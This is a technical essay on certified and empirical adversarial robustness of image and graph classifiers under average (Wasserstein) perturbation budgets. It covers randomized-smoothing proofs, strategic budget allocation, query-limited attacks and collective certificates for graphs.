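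Gaussian noise changes each pixel value independently and at random, with standard deviation σ. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is heavy noise. At that level, the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 picture typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28, or 55 times that of a perturbation of length 0.5. The attacker may know everything about the classifier except the noise the classifier is about to draw.

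### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of Kumar et al. bounds how far the mean of h̄ can fall when the data distribution moves from D to any D̃ within Wasserstein distance ε of D. The proof has three steps.

It begins with a coupling. Since the distance is at most ε, some transport plan π matches clean data points with attacked ones at an average cost of at most ε. Changing a label costs infinity, so every matched pair consists of two images x and x̃ with the same label y, and the change in accuracy is an average over these pairs:

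$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D}[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}[\bar h]\Big|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\bar h(x,y)-\bar h(\tilde x,y)\big|.$$

The next step deals with one pair at a time. Noise around x produces one cloud of noisy copies, and noise around x̃ produces another. The two values of h̄ are the shares of each cloud that the ordinary classifier gets right. They can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If μ and μ̃ are the densities of the clouds, then for h̄(x, y) ≥ h̄(x̃, y)

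$$\bar h(x,y)-\bar h(\tilde x,y)=\int h\,(\mu-\tilde\mu)\ \le\ \int_{\mu>\tilde\mu}(\mu-\tilde\mu)=\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\mu).$$

The inequality holds because h lies between 0 and 1. The worst classifier for this pair would be right exactly where the first cloud is denser than the second.

For Gaussian noise, the two clouds have the same shape and differ only along the line between x and x̃. If s is the distance between the images, the densities are equal halfway along, at s/2 from each centre. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

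$$\mathrm{TV}=\Phi\Big(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(-\frac{s}{2\sigma}\Big)=\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)=:\psi(s).$$

The last step passes from single pairs to the whole distribution. The function ψ is concave for positive s, since each further unit of distance adds less than the one before. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

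$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\psi(\|x-\tilde x\|_2)\big]\ \le\ \psi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x-\tilde x\|_2\big)\ \le\ \psi(\varepsilon).$$

The randomised classifier's accuracy under any attack with an average ℓ2 budget of ε is therefore at least its accuracy on clean data minus erf(ε/(2√2σ)). This bound holds for any choice of ordinary classifier.

The bound depends only on the ratio of ε to σ. These are the largest possible losses in percentage points:

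| Average budget ε | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 38.3 |

### Why noise blunts selection

Against a deterministic classifier, flipping an input at distance r brings one error for r units of perturbation. If inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, the return 1/r has no upper limit, which is why the small-budget law starts with an infinite slope. Noise imposes a limit. The slope of ψ is greatest at zero, where it equals

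$$\psi'(0)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

so no input returns more than this per unit, however vulnerable it is. For σ = 0.5 the limit is 0.80 errors per unit of perturbation. If f(0) = 1, a strategic attack with ε = 0.01 adds about 14 percentage points of error to a deterministic classifier, compared with at most 0.8 for the randomised one. At ε = 0.0001 the figures are 1.4 and 0.008.

Jensen's inequality also means that distributing the budget unevenly can't raise the ceiling on lost accuracy. With σ = 0.5, moving every image by 0.5 could lower accuracy by up to 38.3 points. With the same budget, moving half the images by 1 could lower it by at most half of 68.3, or 34.1 points, and moving a tenth of them by 5 could lower it by at most 10. The ceiling is the same for the uniform budget, the average budget and every order in between.

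A strategic attacker may still do much better than a uniform one below that ceiling. Suppose that every image lies at distance 1.163 from the flat boundary of a linear classifier. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels a single noisy copy correctly 99 per cent of the time. A uniform attacker who moves every image by 0.1 lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. With the same average budget, a strategic attacker can move 6 per cent of the images by 1.65 each, which takes them about 0.49 past the boundary, and lower accuracy by 5.0 points. Overshooting helps because the classifier still labels a noisy copy of an image exactly on the boundary correctly half the time. Without noise, the threshold attack would have flipped 8.6 per cent of the images.

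### The price in clean accuracy

Noise does the most harm to the inputs that a strategic attacker would flip first. For an image just on the correct side of a flat boundary, noise lowers the probability of a correct classification from 1 to about one half, even without an attacker.

A linear classifier with distances spread evenly between 0 and 1 shows how this price compares with the benefit. The table gives the exact accuracy under the strongest attack without noise, and the accuracy that Theorem 1 guarantees with it, in per cent:

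| Average budget ε | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96.0 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | 85.9 | 92.0 | 79.7 |
| 0.1 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 72.5 |
| 0.25 | 29.3 | 17.1 | 60.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 42.2 |

Heavy noise immediately lowers accuracy by 19.5 points and makes up for that loss only when the budget exceeds about 0.023. Light noise lowers accuracy by 4 points, but its guarantee soon disappears as the budget grows.

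A defender who knows the budget can choose σ to suit it. For small σ and a flat boundary, the noise lowers clean accuracy by about f(0)σ/√(2π), and the attacker can remove up to ε/(σ√(2π)) more. The sum is smallest at σ = √(ε/f(0)), where it equals about 0.80√(f(0)ε). This loss still grows as √ε, but it is a little over half the 1.41√(f(0)ε) that a deterministic classifier loses. The finite slope in ε applies only while σ stays fixed, and the noise then lowers clean accuracy even when there is no attack.

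How much accuracy a neural network loses to the added noise also depends on how well it has learned to classify noisy images. Kumar and colleagues used ResNet-110 networks that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had trained on noisy images, and tested each at the noise level it was trained on. They also applied Theorem 1 to training sets deliberately perturbed to make them useless for learning. Noise kept the accuracies on perturbed and clean images close together, but they report that it substantially reduced overall accuracy.

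Sometimes the added noise lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but an attack cannot lower it further. If the attacker can only rotate an image's hues, the defender can rotate them by a random angle anywhere on the colour circle. The attacker's rotation then leaves the distribution of noisy copies unchanged, so ψ is zero. The guaranteed accuracy was 87.9 per cent for hue shifts of any size. No similar method works for arbitrary pixel changes, because the distribution of copies under Gaussian noise always depends on the original image.

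### One noisy copy, not a majority vote

Most earlier work on noise-based certificates used a different classifier, which runs the ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. With enough copies, the outcome of this vote is practically certain, so the classifier is again deterministic, with a sharp boundary. Theorem 1 covers the expected accuracy of a prediction from one noisy copy and does not apply to the vote.

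The linear classifier shows the difference. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so most noisy copies of an image fall on the same side of a flat boundary as the image. The vote therefore returns the label the classifier would give without noise. This means the vote restores both the 100 per cent clean accuracy in the table above and the full vulnerability to a strategic attacker.

Suppose the classifier labels a single noisy copy correctly 51 per cent of the time for every image, again with σ = 0.5 and a flat boundary. The vote is right on all of them, but each image is only 0.0125 from a point where the vote is wrong. An average budget of 0.013 is enough to reduce the vote's accuracy to zero, while accuracy on a single noisy copy drops by only about one point, to 50 per cent.

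Theorem 1 implies a weak guarantee for the vote. When the vote is wrong on an image, at most half of the copies are classified correctly, so a single copy is misclassified with probability at least one half. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the single-copy error rate. If single-copy accuracy on clean inputs is 90 per cent, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the error rate is at most 18 per cent for single copies and at most 36 per cent for the vote.

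Predicting from one noisy copy needs only one run of the network, but the same image can get a different label each time. The guarantee limits the error rate of each prediction, not the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Someone who submits an image repeatedly gets a new noise draw each time, so an image that is misclassified on 5 per cent of draws has a 51 per cent chance of being misclassified at least once in 14 attempts.

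### Measuring the guarantee

Theorem 1 needs the randomised classifier's exact accuracy on clean data, which nobody can observe. Kumar and colleagues instead use samples to calculate a lower bound on it with the Clopper-Pearson method. The bound is the lowest true accuracy that would give at least the observed number of correct answers with probability at least α. They usually set α to 0.001, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

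In the experiments with colour and brightness, 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. At an accuracy near 60 per cent, this gives a margin of about half a percentage point. But CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so 100,000 samples from the test set include about ten noisy copies of each. Repeated copies reduce the uncertainty due to noise, but not that due to which pictures are in the test set. A guarantee for the whole data distribution would need independently drawn pictures, with one noisy copy of each. With 10,000 such pictures, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points.

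### How good is the guaranteed accuracy?

Kumar and colleagues found a large gap between their guarantee and the accuracy of the undefended classifier under attack. This large gap can't extend to a zero budget, where there is no attack and the undefended classifier has the advantage of clean inputs.

An undefended classifier is a weak comparison, though. In the 2025 version of their paper, Le and colleagues attacked six CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations. With an average budget of 0.5, their search reduced the networks' accuracies to between 27.79 and 57.42 per cent. At this budget, an attack could lower the accuracy of a classifier using noise with σ = 0.5 by up to 38.3 points. To guarantee the accuracy that the weakest of the six networks retained, a classifier given one noisy copy of each input would therefore need 66.1 per cent accuracy without an attack. To guarantee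 the accuracy of the best, it would need 95.7 per cent, or 77.2 per cent with σ = 1.

Those networks have no guarantee, and a better search might lower their figures, so the comparison favours them. It still suggests that noise, unlike adversarial training, gives a defender assurance against untried attacks, though possibly with lower accuracy against existing ones.

### Certified distances in the threshold formula

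The second route applies to any deterministic classifier, including one that takes a majority vote. Suppose the defender can prove for each image that no perturbation shorter than r̲(x) causes an error. This certified distance never exceeds r(x).

An attack that causes an error on x with probability a(x) must satisfy E[a(x)r(x)] ≤ ε. The certified distance r̲(x) is at most the true distance r(x), so the attack also satisfies E[a(x)r̲(x)] ≤ ε. Using certified distances therefore keeps every attack that was within budget and may allow others, so the greatest error rate under the new constraint is an upper bound on the true one. The same threshold rule computes this bound, with r̲(x) in place of r(x).

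In the ten-input example, suppose the defender can certify only half of each true distance. With ε = 0.25, the total budget is 2.5. The certified distances of the seven nearest correct inputs add up to 1.85, which leaves 0.65. The next input has a certified distance of 1, so the remainder covers 65 per cent of it. Including the input that is already wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 86.5 per cent, while the true value is 70 per cent.

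More generally, if every certified distance is at least r(x)/k for some k ≥ 1, then the certified error at budget ε is at most the true error at kε. A minimum-norm attack supplies distances r̂(x) that are never too small, and the two together bracket the unknown worst case:

$$E_{\hat r}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ E_{r}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ E_{\underline r}(\varepsilon).$$

Here E with a subscript is the error rate that the threshold rule gives for those distances. For each image, the ratio r̂(x)/r̲(x) limits how far off the search's estimate can be.

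The price formula offers a convenient way to extend the bound beyond a test set. For any fixed price t,

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \varepsilon t+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\max\{0,\,1-t\,\underline r(x)\}\big].$$

A defender can pick t on one set of images and then average the last term over a fresh set. Each image contributes a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. With 10,000 fresh images, adding 1.9 percentage points to the error bound makes it hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

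### Certified distances from votes

Noise can supply the certified distances too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the true label wins a share q > 1/2 of the noisy copies, the vote can't change for any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

$$\underline r(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

For q = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified distance is 1.163. If q were 0.99 for every image, an average budget of 0.1 could flip the vote on at most 8.6 per cent of images, which guarantees an accuracy of 91.4 per cent. Theorem 1 guarantees 91.0 per cent for a single copy of each of the same images. The certified distance shrinks to zero as q approaches 1/2, so the strategic attacker could quickly reduce the vote's certified accuracy if many images had q near 1/2.

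Certifying votes takes far more computation. Kumar and colleagues note that their certificate for an entire distribution needs roughly as many samples as the older method needs for one image. If each image needs 100,000 samples, which take 25 seconds, certifying 10,000 images would take almost three days. If each certificate fails with a probability of 0.001, the defender should expect about ten wrong certificates. Counting those images as errors that use none of the attacker's budget adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected error rate.

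Neither Kumar and colleagues nor the other works on certificates discussed here put certified distances into the threshold formula. Le and colleagues came close in their 2025 version, where the attack sorted images by estimated distance and used the budget on the smallest distances first. With certified distances in place of the estimates, the same few lines of code would produce a guarantee instead of an attack.

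### Certificates for the loss

Other certificates for Wasserstein balls bound a loss instead of the error rate. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) bounds the worst-case mean loss of a classifier that adds noise to its inputs, and includes a training algorithm to improve that bound. Its budget limits the distance between clean inputs and attacked inputs with noise added, so the noise uses some of the budget, whereas in Theorem 1 the attacker can use all of it.

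The 2025 version of Le and colleagues' paper derived certificates from the steepness of the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. Let J be the matrix of slopes in a region. For ℓ2 perturbations and order 1, they prove that

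$$\sup_{W_1(D,\tilde D)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell]+L\varepsilon,\qquad L=\sqrt2\,\max_{\text{regions}}\|J\|,$$

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The loss ℓ can be cross-entropy or the best rival score minus the true label's score. They prove similar bounds for networks with smooth activations and for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and illustrate them on a toy network.

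They also prove that the worst-case loss is at least the clean loss plus lε, where l is the fastest rate at which a rival label's score can keep gaining on the true label's along an endless straight path. The bound is tight when l equals L. The proof attacks a single image and moves a small share of its probability very far away, where the loss is enormous. With 10,000 images, ε = 0.5 and a move of one million units, that share is half a per cent. The attack raises the mean loss by about 0.5l but adds at most half a millionth to the error rate, so a tight bound on the loss is little guide to the number of errors. The attacked image also has values far outside the range of any picture. The 2026 revision studies the error count instead and replaces these results with the theorems on surrogate losses.

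Cross-entropy gives a crude bound on errors. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, so the error rate is at most (E[ℓ] + Lε)/log 2. If the mean loss on clean data is 0.2, the bound is 29 per cent even without an attack.

The constant L is more useful for certifying distances. If the true label's score leads by m(x), an attacker must close that gap, which shrinks by at most L per unit of perturbation, so r(x) ≥ m(x)/L. With m = 5 and L = 100, the certified distance is 0.05. The threshold formula turns these distances into a bound on the error rate. However, a large L makes the certified distances small. Multiplying the steepness of each layer is a quick way to bound L, but it usually overstates L badly in deep networks, and Kumar and colleagues give the extreme size of such constants as a reason to avoid them. Even an exact L reflects the steepest region anywhere in the input space,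 which may be far from any real image.

### Attacking the noisy classifier

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the randomised classifiers to test them in practice. The threshold attack does not apply directly, because each image has a probability of error that rises with the size of the perturbation, rather than a single distance at which its classification changes.

Their attack builds on one that Salman and colleagues designed in 2019 for classifiers that average over noisy copies of the input. It takes 20 steps along the gradient of cross-entropy, averaged over 128 noise draws. The target predicts from one copy, so they averaged the losses of the separate copies instead of taking the loss of the average prediction, but this made very little difference. They attacked 1,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, at each of 16 magnitudes from 1/8 to 2 in steps of 1/8. This took about 41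 million gradient computations per classifier.

They then chose a magnitude for each image. Let G(e) be the increase in the probability of error at magnitude e, estimated from 100 noise draws. The rule selects

$$e^*=\max\{e:\ G(e)/e>\gamma\}$$

and leaves the image unchanged if no magnitude qualifies. As with the undefended classifier, changing γ traces out a curve. They measured the final accuracy on a different set of 100 draws, so that an attack that looked good by luck would get no credit for it. This precaution matters. At magnitude 1/8 with σ = 0.5, the true gain can't exceed 10 points, while 100 draws can misjudge a single error probability near one half by 5 points or more.

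### A flaw in the allocation rule

The rule compares γ with the average gain over the whole perturbation. An attacker with a shared budget should instead consider the gain from the last part of the perturbation, because it could use that part of the budget on other inputs.

A made-up example with two inputs, not taken from the paper, shows the difference. Input A gains 0.40 at magnitude 0.5 and 0.45 at magnitude 1. Input B gains 0.195 at magnitude 0.5 and no more at larger magnitudes. Theorem 1 permits such gains with σ = 0.25, for example. With γ = 0.4, A qualifies at magnitude 1 because 0.45/1 exceeds 0.4, but B doesn't qualify because 0.195/0.5 is only 0.39. The rule therefore perturbs only A, at magnitude 1, and gains 0.45. Perturbing both inputs at magnitude 0.5 uses the same total and gains 0.595, almost a third more.

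The second half of the perturbation on A added only 0.05, or 0.1 per unit, when perturbing B would have added 0.39 per unit. No value of γ makes the rule split a total of 1 equally between A and B. If γ is at least 0.45 but below 0.8, the rule puts 0.5 on A and stops. If γ is above 0.195 but below 0.39, it puts 1 on A and 0.5 on B.

Inputs like A are probably common, because an error probability can't exceed 1. Once the classifier gets nearly every noisy copy wrong, more perturbation achieves almost nothing, but the rule keeps increasing the perturbation until the average gain falls to γ. In the limit of no noise, the gain jumps from 0 to 1 at r(x) and stays there. If the rule could choose any magnitude, it would then perturb every input it attacks by almost 1/γ, however near the boundary the input was. On the ten inputs from earlier, with ε = 0.25, it would cause five errors, compared with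 seven for the threshold attack.

Subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of perturbation corrects this. For each image, the attacker picks the magnitude e with the largest G(e) − λe, or leaves the image unperturbed if this value is negative for every magnitude. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.39 gives the equal split between A and B. The linear program of Le and colleagues would also work, with the 16 attacked copies as candidates and their error probabilities in place of the zeros and ones.

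The accuracy curve that Kumar and colleagues reported for attacked randomised classifiers can therefore lie above what their own searches could have achieved. They also plot e\* as the budget used, although the actual perturbation may be smaller, which can raise the curve further. How much a better allocation would lower it depends on how quickly the gains level off on real images. Recomputing the curve would take no new attacks, since the 16 gains per image are enough to find a better allocation. The guarantee from Theorem 1 still holds because its proof covers every way of dividing the budget. But some of the gap between the guarantee and the measured accuracy may come from the attacker dividing the budget poorly, and that part isn't extra robustness.

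## Whether real attackers face an average budget

Researchers usually limit perturbations because a small change shouldn't alter what an image shows, as Carlini and colleagues explain. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed also has reason to limit them, since people may spot a large change. Both reasons apply to each image separately. If a moderator sees that someone has tampered with one photograph, the hundred untouched photographs around it don't hide the attack. Yet under an average budget, those hundred allow the attacker to make a larger change to the one. In the ten-input example, an average limit of 0.25 permits a perturbation of 0.9. A large enough perturbation could turn a cat into a dog, and the answer "dog" would then be correct, although r(x) counts it as an error.

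### When the risk of detection adds up

How much force this objection has depends on how the chance of detection grows with the size of the change. Suppose someone inspects each input independently and notices a perturbation of size s with a small probability q(s). The attacker then escapes notice on every input with probability

$$\prod_i\big(1-q(s_i)\big)\approx \exp\Big(-\sum_i q(s_i)\Big).$$

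To keep this probability above some level, the attacker must limit the sum of the q(sᵢ), even if a single detection ends the attack. If q(s) is proportional to s, this limits the total perturbation, so the attacker has an average budget. If q(s) is proportional to sᵖ, the attacker has a budget of order p. If nobody notices a change smaller than c and everybody notices a larger one, the budget is uniform. Human eyesight is probably closer to the uniform case, because people miss very faint changes, but only experiments with human observers could establish the shape of q.

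A limit on total risk doesn't grow with the number of inputs, so the average budget shrinks as the attacker handles more of them. If the total perturbation is B and there are N inputs, the average budget is B/N. The small-budget law then gives about

$$N\sqrt{2f(0)B/N}=\sqrt{2f(0)BN}$$

new errors. With B = 2 and distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 20 errors among 100 inputs and 200 among 10,000. An attacker who perturbs every input equally gets only two in either case. The strategic attacker gains from a larger pool because it contains more inputs very close to the boundary.

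Neither kind of budget describes every attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who modifies a malicious program to evade detection has to preserve its harmful behaviour, but the size of the change may not matter.

### Changes that nobody is trying to hide

An average budget also suits the natural changes in light and weather that Kumar and colleagues wanted to cover. A limit on each image from a car's camera would have to be large enough for the most extreme conditions, while an average measures how much the images change overall.

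However, the weather doesn't depend on which pictures are most vulnerable. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues tested their undefended classifiers with random colour changes, and noted that an adversarial search could lower the accuracy further. So for natural changes, the strategic attacker's error rate is an upper bound rather than a prediction. Kumar and colleagues also list weather patterns among the harder cases that still need work, since a fixed measure such as the ℓ2 norm may describe such changes badly.

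Bai and colleagues justify the Wasserstein ball by uncertainty about the data. They distinguish risk, such as the random starting weights of a network, from Knightian uncertainty, which includes doubt about whether the data set describes reality well. A guarantee for every distribution in the ball still holds if the true distribution differs slightly from the data set. Bai and colleagues turn bounds for the ball into guarantees for new data using a result by Fournier and Guillin (2015) on how quickly samples approach the distribution they come from.

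This works less well for pictures than it sounds. In d dimensions, the general bound on the order-1 distance between n samples and the distribution they were drawn from shrinks like n^(−1/d). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so going from 10,000 pictures to a million reduces the bound by only about 0.15 per cent. Real pictures fill only a small part of the space, so the distance may shrink faster, but a ball wide enough to cover sampling error could still be too wide for a useful guarantee. For the accuracy of one fixed classifier, an ordinary confidence interval handles sampling error far better. The ball is more useful when the data may be wrong in ways that a larger sample wouldn't correct.

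In finance, for example, *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) attacks neural networks that choose trades to offset financial risk. Each input is a path of market prices. The attack gives each path its own perturbation size and limits only the order-p mean of these sizes over all the paths. The perturbation can represent an error in the assumed behaviour of the market, so a perturbed path does not have to get past an inspector.

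### Adding a cap on each input

An average budget can also come with a cap c on every single perturbation. The attacker still flips inputs in order of distance, but stops at the cap if the budget hasn't run out by then. The attack threshold becomes the smaller of γ and c. If E(ε) is the worst-case error rate without a cap and F(c) is the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ c, the new worst case is

$$\min\{E(\varepsilon),\,F(c)\}.$$

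For the ten inputs with ε = 0.25, this gives:

| Cap | Farthest input flipped | Total perturbation used, out of 2.5 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or none | 0.9 | 2.5 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 30% |

A capped attacker can never cause more errors than a uniform attacker with limit c. If the attacker's only constraint is that people might notice changes to individual images, a defender should therefore find the perturbation size at which people notice and test with a uniform budget of that size. The average budget matters only if something else limits the total perturbation, such as detection risks that add up across images.

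On real networks, a tight cap can remove most of the strategic attacker's advantage. Take the earlier selection of errors that uniform attacks found on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In units of 1/255, its mean perturbation is at most

$$0.0534\times 2+0.0651\times 4+0.1720\times 8\approx 1.7.$$

With a cap of 8/255, an average budget of 1.7/255 is thus enough to match the uniform attack, which brings accuracy down to 55.54 per cent. Raising the average budget to 8/255 would lower accuracy further only if the uniform attack had missed some errors possible within the cap. Without the cap, Le and colleagues brought accuracy down to 12.89 per cent with an average budget of 8/255.

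The cap may also vary between images, since noise is harder to see on grass than in a clear sky. The attacker then ignores every image whose distance exceeds its cap and flips the nearest of the rest. In Le and colleagues' linear program, this only requires deleting the candidates beyond each image's cap.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) combines a budget shared by the pixels of a single image with a cap on each pixel. When the most useful pixels approach their caps, the attack moves the remaining budget to others. The analogy with a set of images is loose, because a pixel at its cap still contributes to the error, while an image whose cap is below r(x) contributes nothing.

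### What the attacker has to know

Bai and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the network and the data distribution. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume that the attacker fully knows the defence, because a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one. This is a sound rule for testing, but it is little help in predicting how well a typical attacker would do.

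The threshold rule requires true labels because the attacker has to recognise inputs that are already misclassified. Kumar and colleagues gave their attack the correct label of every test image. A spammer knows the correct labels of their own messages, but someone who tampers with other people's pictures would have to label them or trust the classifier's answers. Suppose the ten inputs have two possible labels and the misclassified one needs a perturbation of 0.1 to be classified correctly. An attacker who trusts the classifier uses 0.1 of the budget to correct that mistake. Flipping the inputs at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 then leaves 0.8, which is too little for the one at 0.9, so the attack produces five errors instead of seven.

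Attackers can estimate distances most easily when they have access to the network's gradients. Without that access, they can search on similar networks of their own and hope that the distances are about the same.

The threshold γ depends on the distances of inputs that the attacker may not have seen yet. The attacker only needs to know how the distances are spread, not the whole data distribution, and can estimate that spread from a sample. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, the correct threshold is 0.2. With 1,000 sample images, the estimate of the mean perturbation has a standard error of about 8 per cent of the budget. The resulting error rate is typically within a percentage point of the 20 per cent that the attacker could reach with perfect knowledge.

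Once γ is fixed, the attacker can decide whether to attack each input as it arrives. Suppose the ten inputs arrive in the order 2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 3, 0.3, 1.2. With γ = 1, the attacker skips the first, flips the second and ends with seven errors. An attacker without a threshold, who flips every input the remaining budget allows, uses 2 on the first input and the remaining 0.5 on the inputs at 0.1 and 0.4, and ends with four errors. Both totals include the input at 0, which was wrong from the start.

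A threshold from old data can fail if the stream changes. If many more inputs than expected lie just below γ, the attacker overspends and must lower γ for the rest. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* includes a similar adjustment for batches of training images at order 2. The method keeps a running estimate of Υ, the typical steepness of the loss, and gives a batch b the budget

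$$\varepsilon_b=\frac{\varepsilon}{\Upsilon}\Big(\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{x\in b} g(x)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where g(x) is the gradient norm. A batch twice as steep as usual gets twice the budget. If Υ is accurate, the squared batch budgets average ε², as the overall limit requires. An attacker could divide a stream into batches and do the same.

### Queries shared across a batch of images

Attackers more clearly have to divide a budget among inputs when the limited resource is something other than perturbation. The following experiments are simulations on public data sets. They measure what an attacker could gain by choosing which inputs to attack, but don't show that anyone has attacked a deployed system this way.

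*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can't see inside the target network and must submit images to obtain its scores. Each query costs money and may expose the attacker. The paper cites evidence that a defender can recognise an attack from the record of past queries, so in this setting the risk builds up from one image to the next.

The attacker starts with a pool of images and wants to cause as many errors as possible in the target network for the number of queries it makes. It first attacks its own local networks. It ranks the images by how many local networks it fooled and then by how few steps this took, and submits each altered image to the target once. If this doesn't cause enough errors, it ranks the remaining images by how close the target's scores are to an error. It then starts a slower search on each, with up to 4,000 queries per CIFAR-10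 image.

Suya and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network trained to resist attacks, using three ordinary local networks. The table gives the mean number of queries over five runs:

| Errors wanted | Best order in hindsight | Ranked images | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20.4 | 24,054 |
| 20 | 20 | 54.2 | 49,372 |
| 50 | 50 | 218.2 | 125,327 |
| 100 | 107.8 | 826.2 | 251,917 |

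The comparison with random order exaggerates the benefit of ranking. The random attacker finishes the search on each image before trying another, so it may use thousands of queries on a difficult image before reaching easier ones. Submitting one altered copy of each image in random order finds ten errors in 100.8 queries. Most of the reduction in queries therefore comes from postponing the long searches, and ranking reduces the number by a further factor of five.

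When the attacker tried every image, the search failed on 34.7 per cent of them. These failures took 4,000 queries each and together used about 84 per cent of all queries. A uniform attacker similarly wastes perturbation on inputs that stay correct.

Finding out which images are easy also takes queries. Without local networks, the attacker needed 1,070 queries to cause ten errors, and presumably used about 1,000 of them to score every image once. Attacking in random order took 25,005 queries. On 100 ImageNet images, ranking by the scores alone took 32,490 queries to cause the first error, compared with 22,178 without ranking.

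These savings don't carry over to an average perturbation budget. Each CIFAR-10 image had its own ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255, so the images shared a query budget but not a perturbation budget. A failed search also uses up queries, whereas an attacker with a perturbation budget can discard a failed perturbation and return the image unchanged. Misjudging which inputs are easy therefore hurts the attacker more under a query budget.

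### Edges shared across a graph

In a graph, one budget of changes can cover many predictions. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked networks that classify the nodes of a single large graph. For example, the nodes may be scientific papers and the edges citations, and the network predicts each paper's topic from its content and its neighbours. The attacker may add or remove a fixed number of edges and tries to cause as many misclassifications as possible.

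Geisler and colleagues arrive at the same order of attack as the threshold rule. They assume that the attacked nodes don't influence each other and that nodes with a larger margin (the correct label's lead over the other labels) require more edge changes to misclassify. Under these assumptions, they prove that attacking correctly classified nodes in order of increasing margin causes the most errors.

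The usual losses don't follow this order. Attacks using cross-entropy used much of the budget on nodes that were already misclassified, while attacks using a loss based on the Carlini-Wagner attack can, in the worst case, use the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their predicted classes. On PubMed, a graph with 19,717 nodes, a greedy attack lowered accuracy twice as much when Geisler and colleagues removed misclassified nodes from the cross-entropy.

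The same correction hardly helped projected gradient descent. After a node flipped, its edges got no further weight, and the projection onto the budget could push the node back across the boundary. Geisler and colleagues instead used a loss that drives nodes some way past the boundary before levelling off. On images, the projection in W-PGD with rectified DLR can also push inputs back across the boundary.

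*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) moves attack budget from low-confidence nodes to high-confidence ones. Although this seems to be the opposite order, it agrees with the threshold rule when the low-confidence nodes have already flipped. Those nodes include many that an earlier attack, Meta-Self, had attacked repeatedly. In three of the four graphs, most nodes had a confidence above 0.9 before the attack, so an attacker who wanted many errors had to attack some of those too.

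### Certificates for a shared graph budget

Previous certificates for graphs tested each node as though the attacker could use the entire budget on it. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, required the attacker to choose one altered graph for all the nodes. This is close to using certified distances in the threshold formula. Let pₙ be the smallest number of changes for which an existing certificate no longer protects node n, and let R(n) be the nodes that can influence its label. If the attacker makes b_m changes at node m and B in total, the number of unprotected nodes is at most

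$$\max_{b,t}\ \sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in R(n)} b_m\ge p_n t_n,\quad \sum_m b_m\le B,\quad 0\le t_n\le 1,\quad b_m\ge 0.$$

If the sets R(n) don't overlap, this is the fractional knapsack problem with pₙ as the certified distance. If they overlap, one change can count towards several nodes.

On Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes, the average certified budget for deleting node attributes rose from 7.18 to 351.73 deletions, or one for every six nodes. This average weights each budget by the share of nodes that remain certified. Computing a certificate took 0.29 seconds.

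Schuchardt and colleagues also tested caps on individual nodes. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, limiting the attacker to one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified share at a total budget of 1,000 deletions. When they limited both the deletions per node and the number of nodes the attacker controlled, the certified share stopped falling beyond a certain total budget. The cap formula levels off in the same way once F(c) is below E(ε). *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) had already reported that a total limit matters more when the attacker has more freedom at each node.

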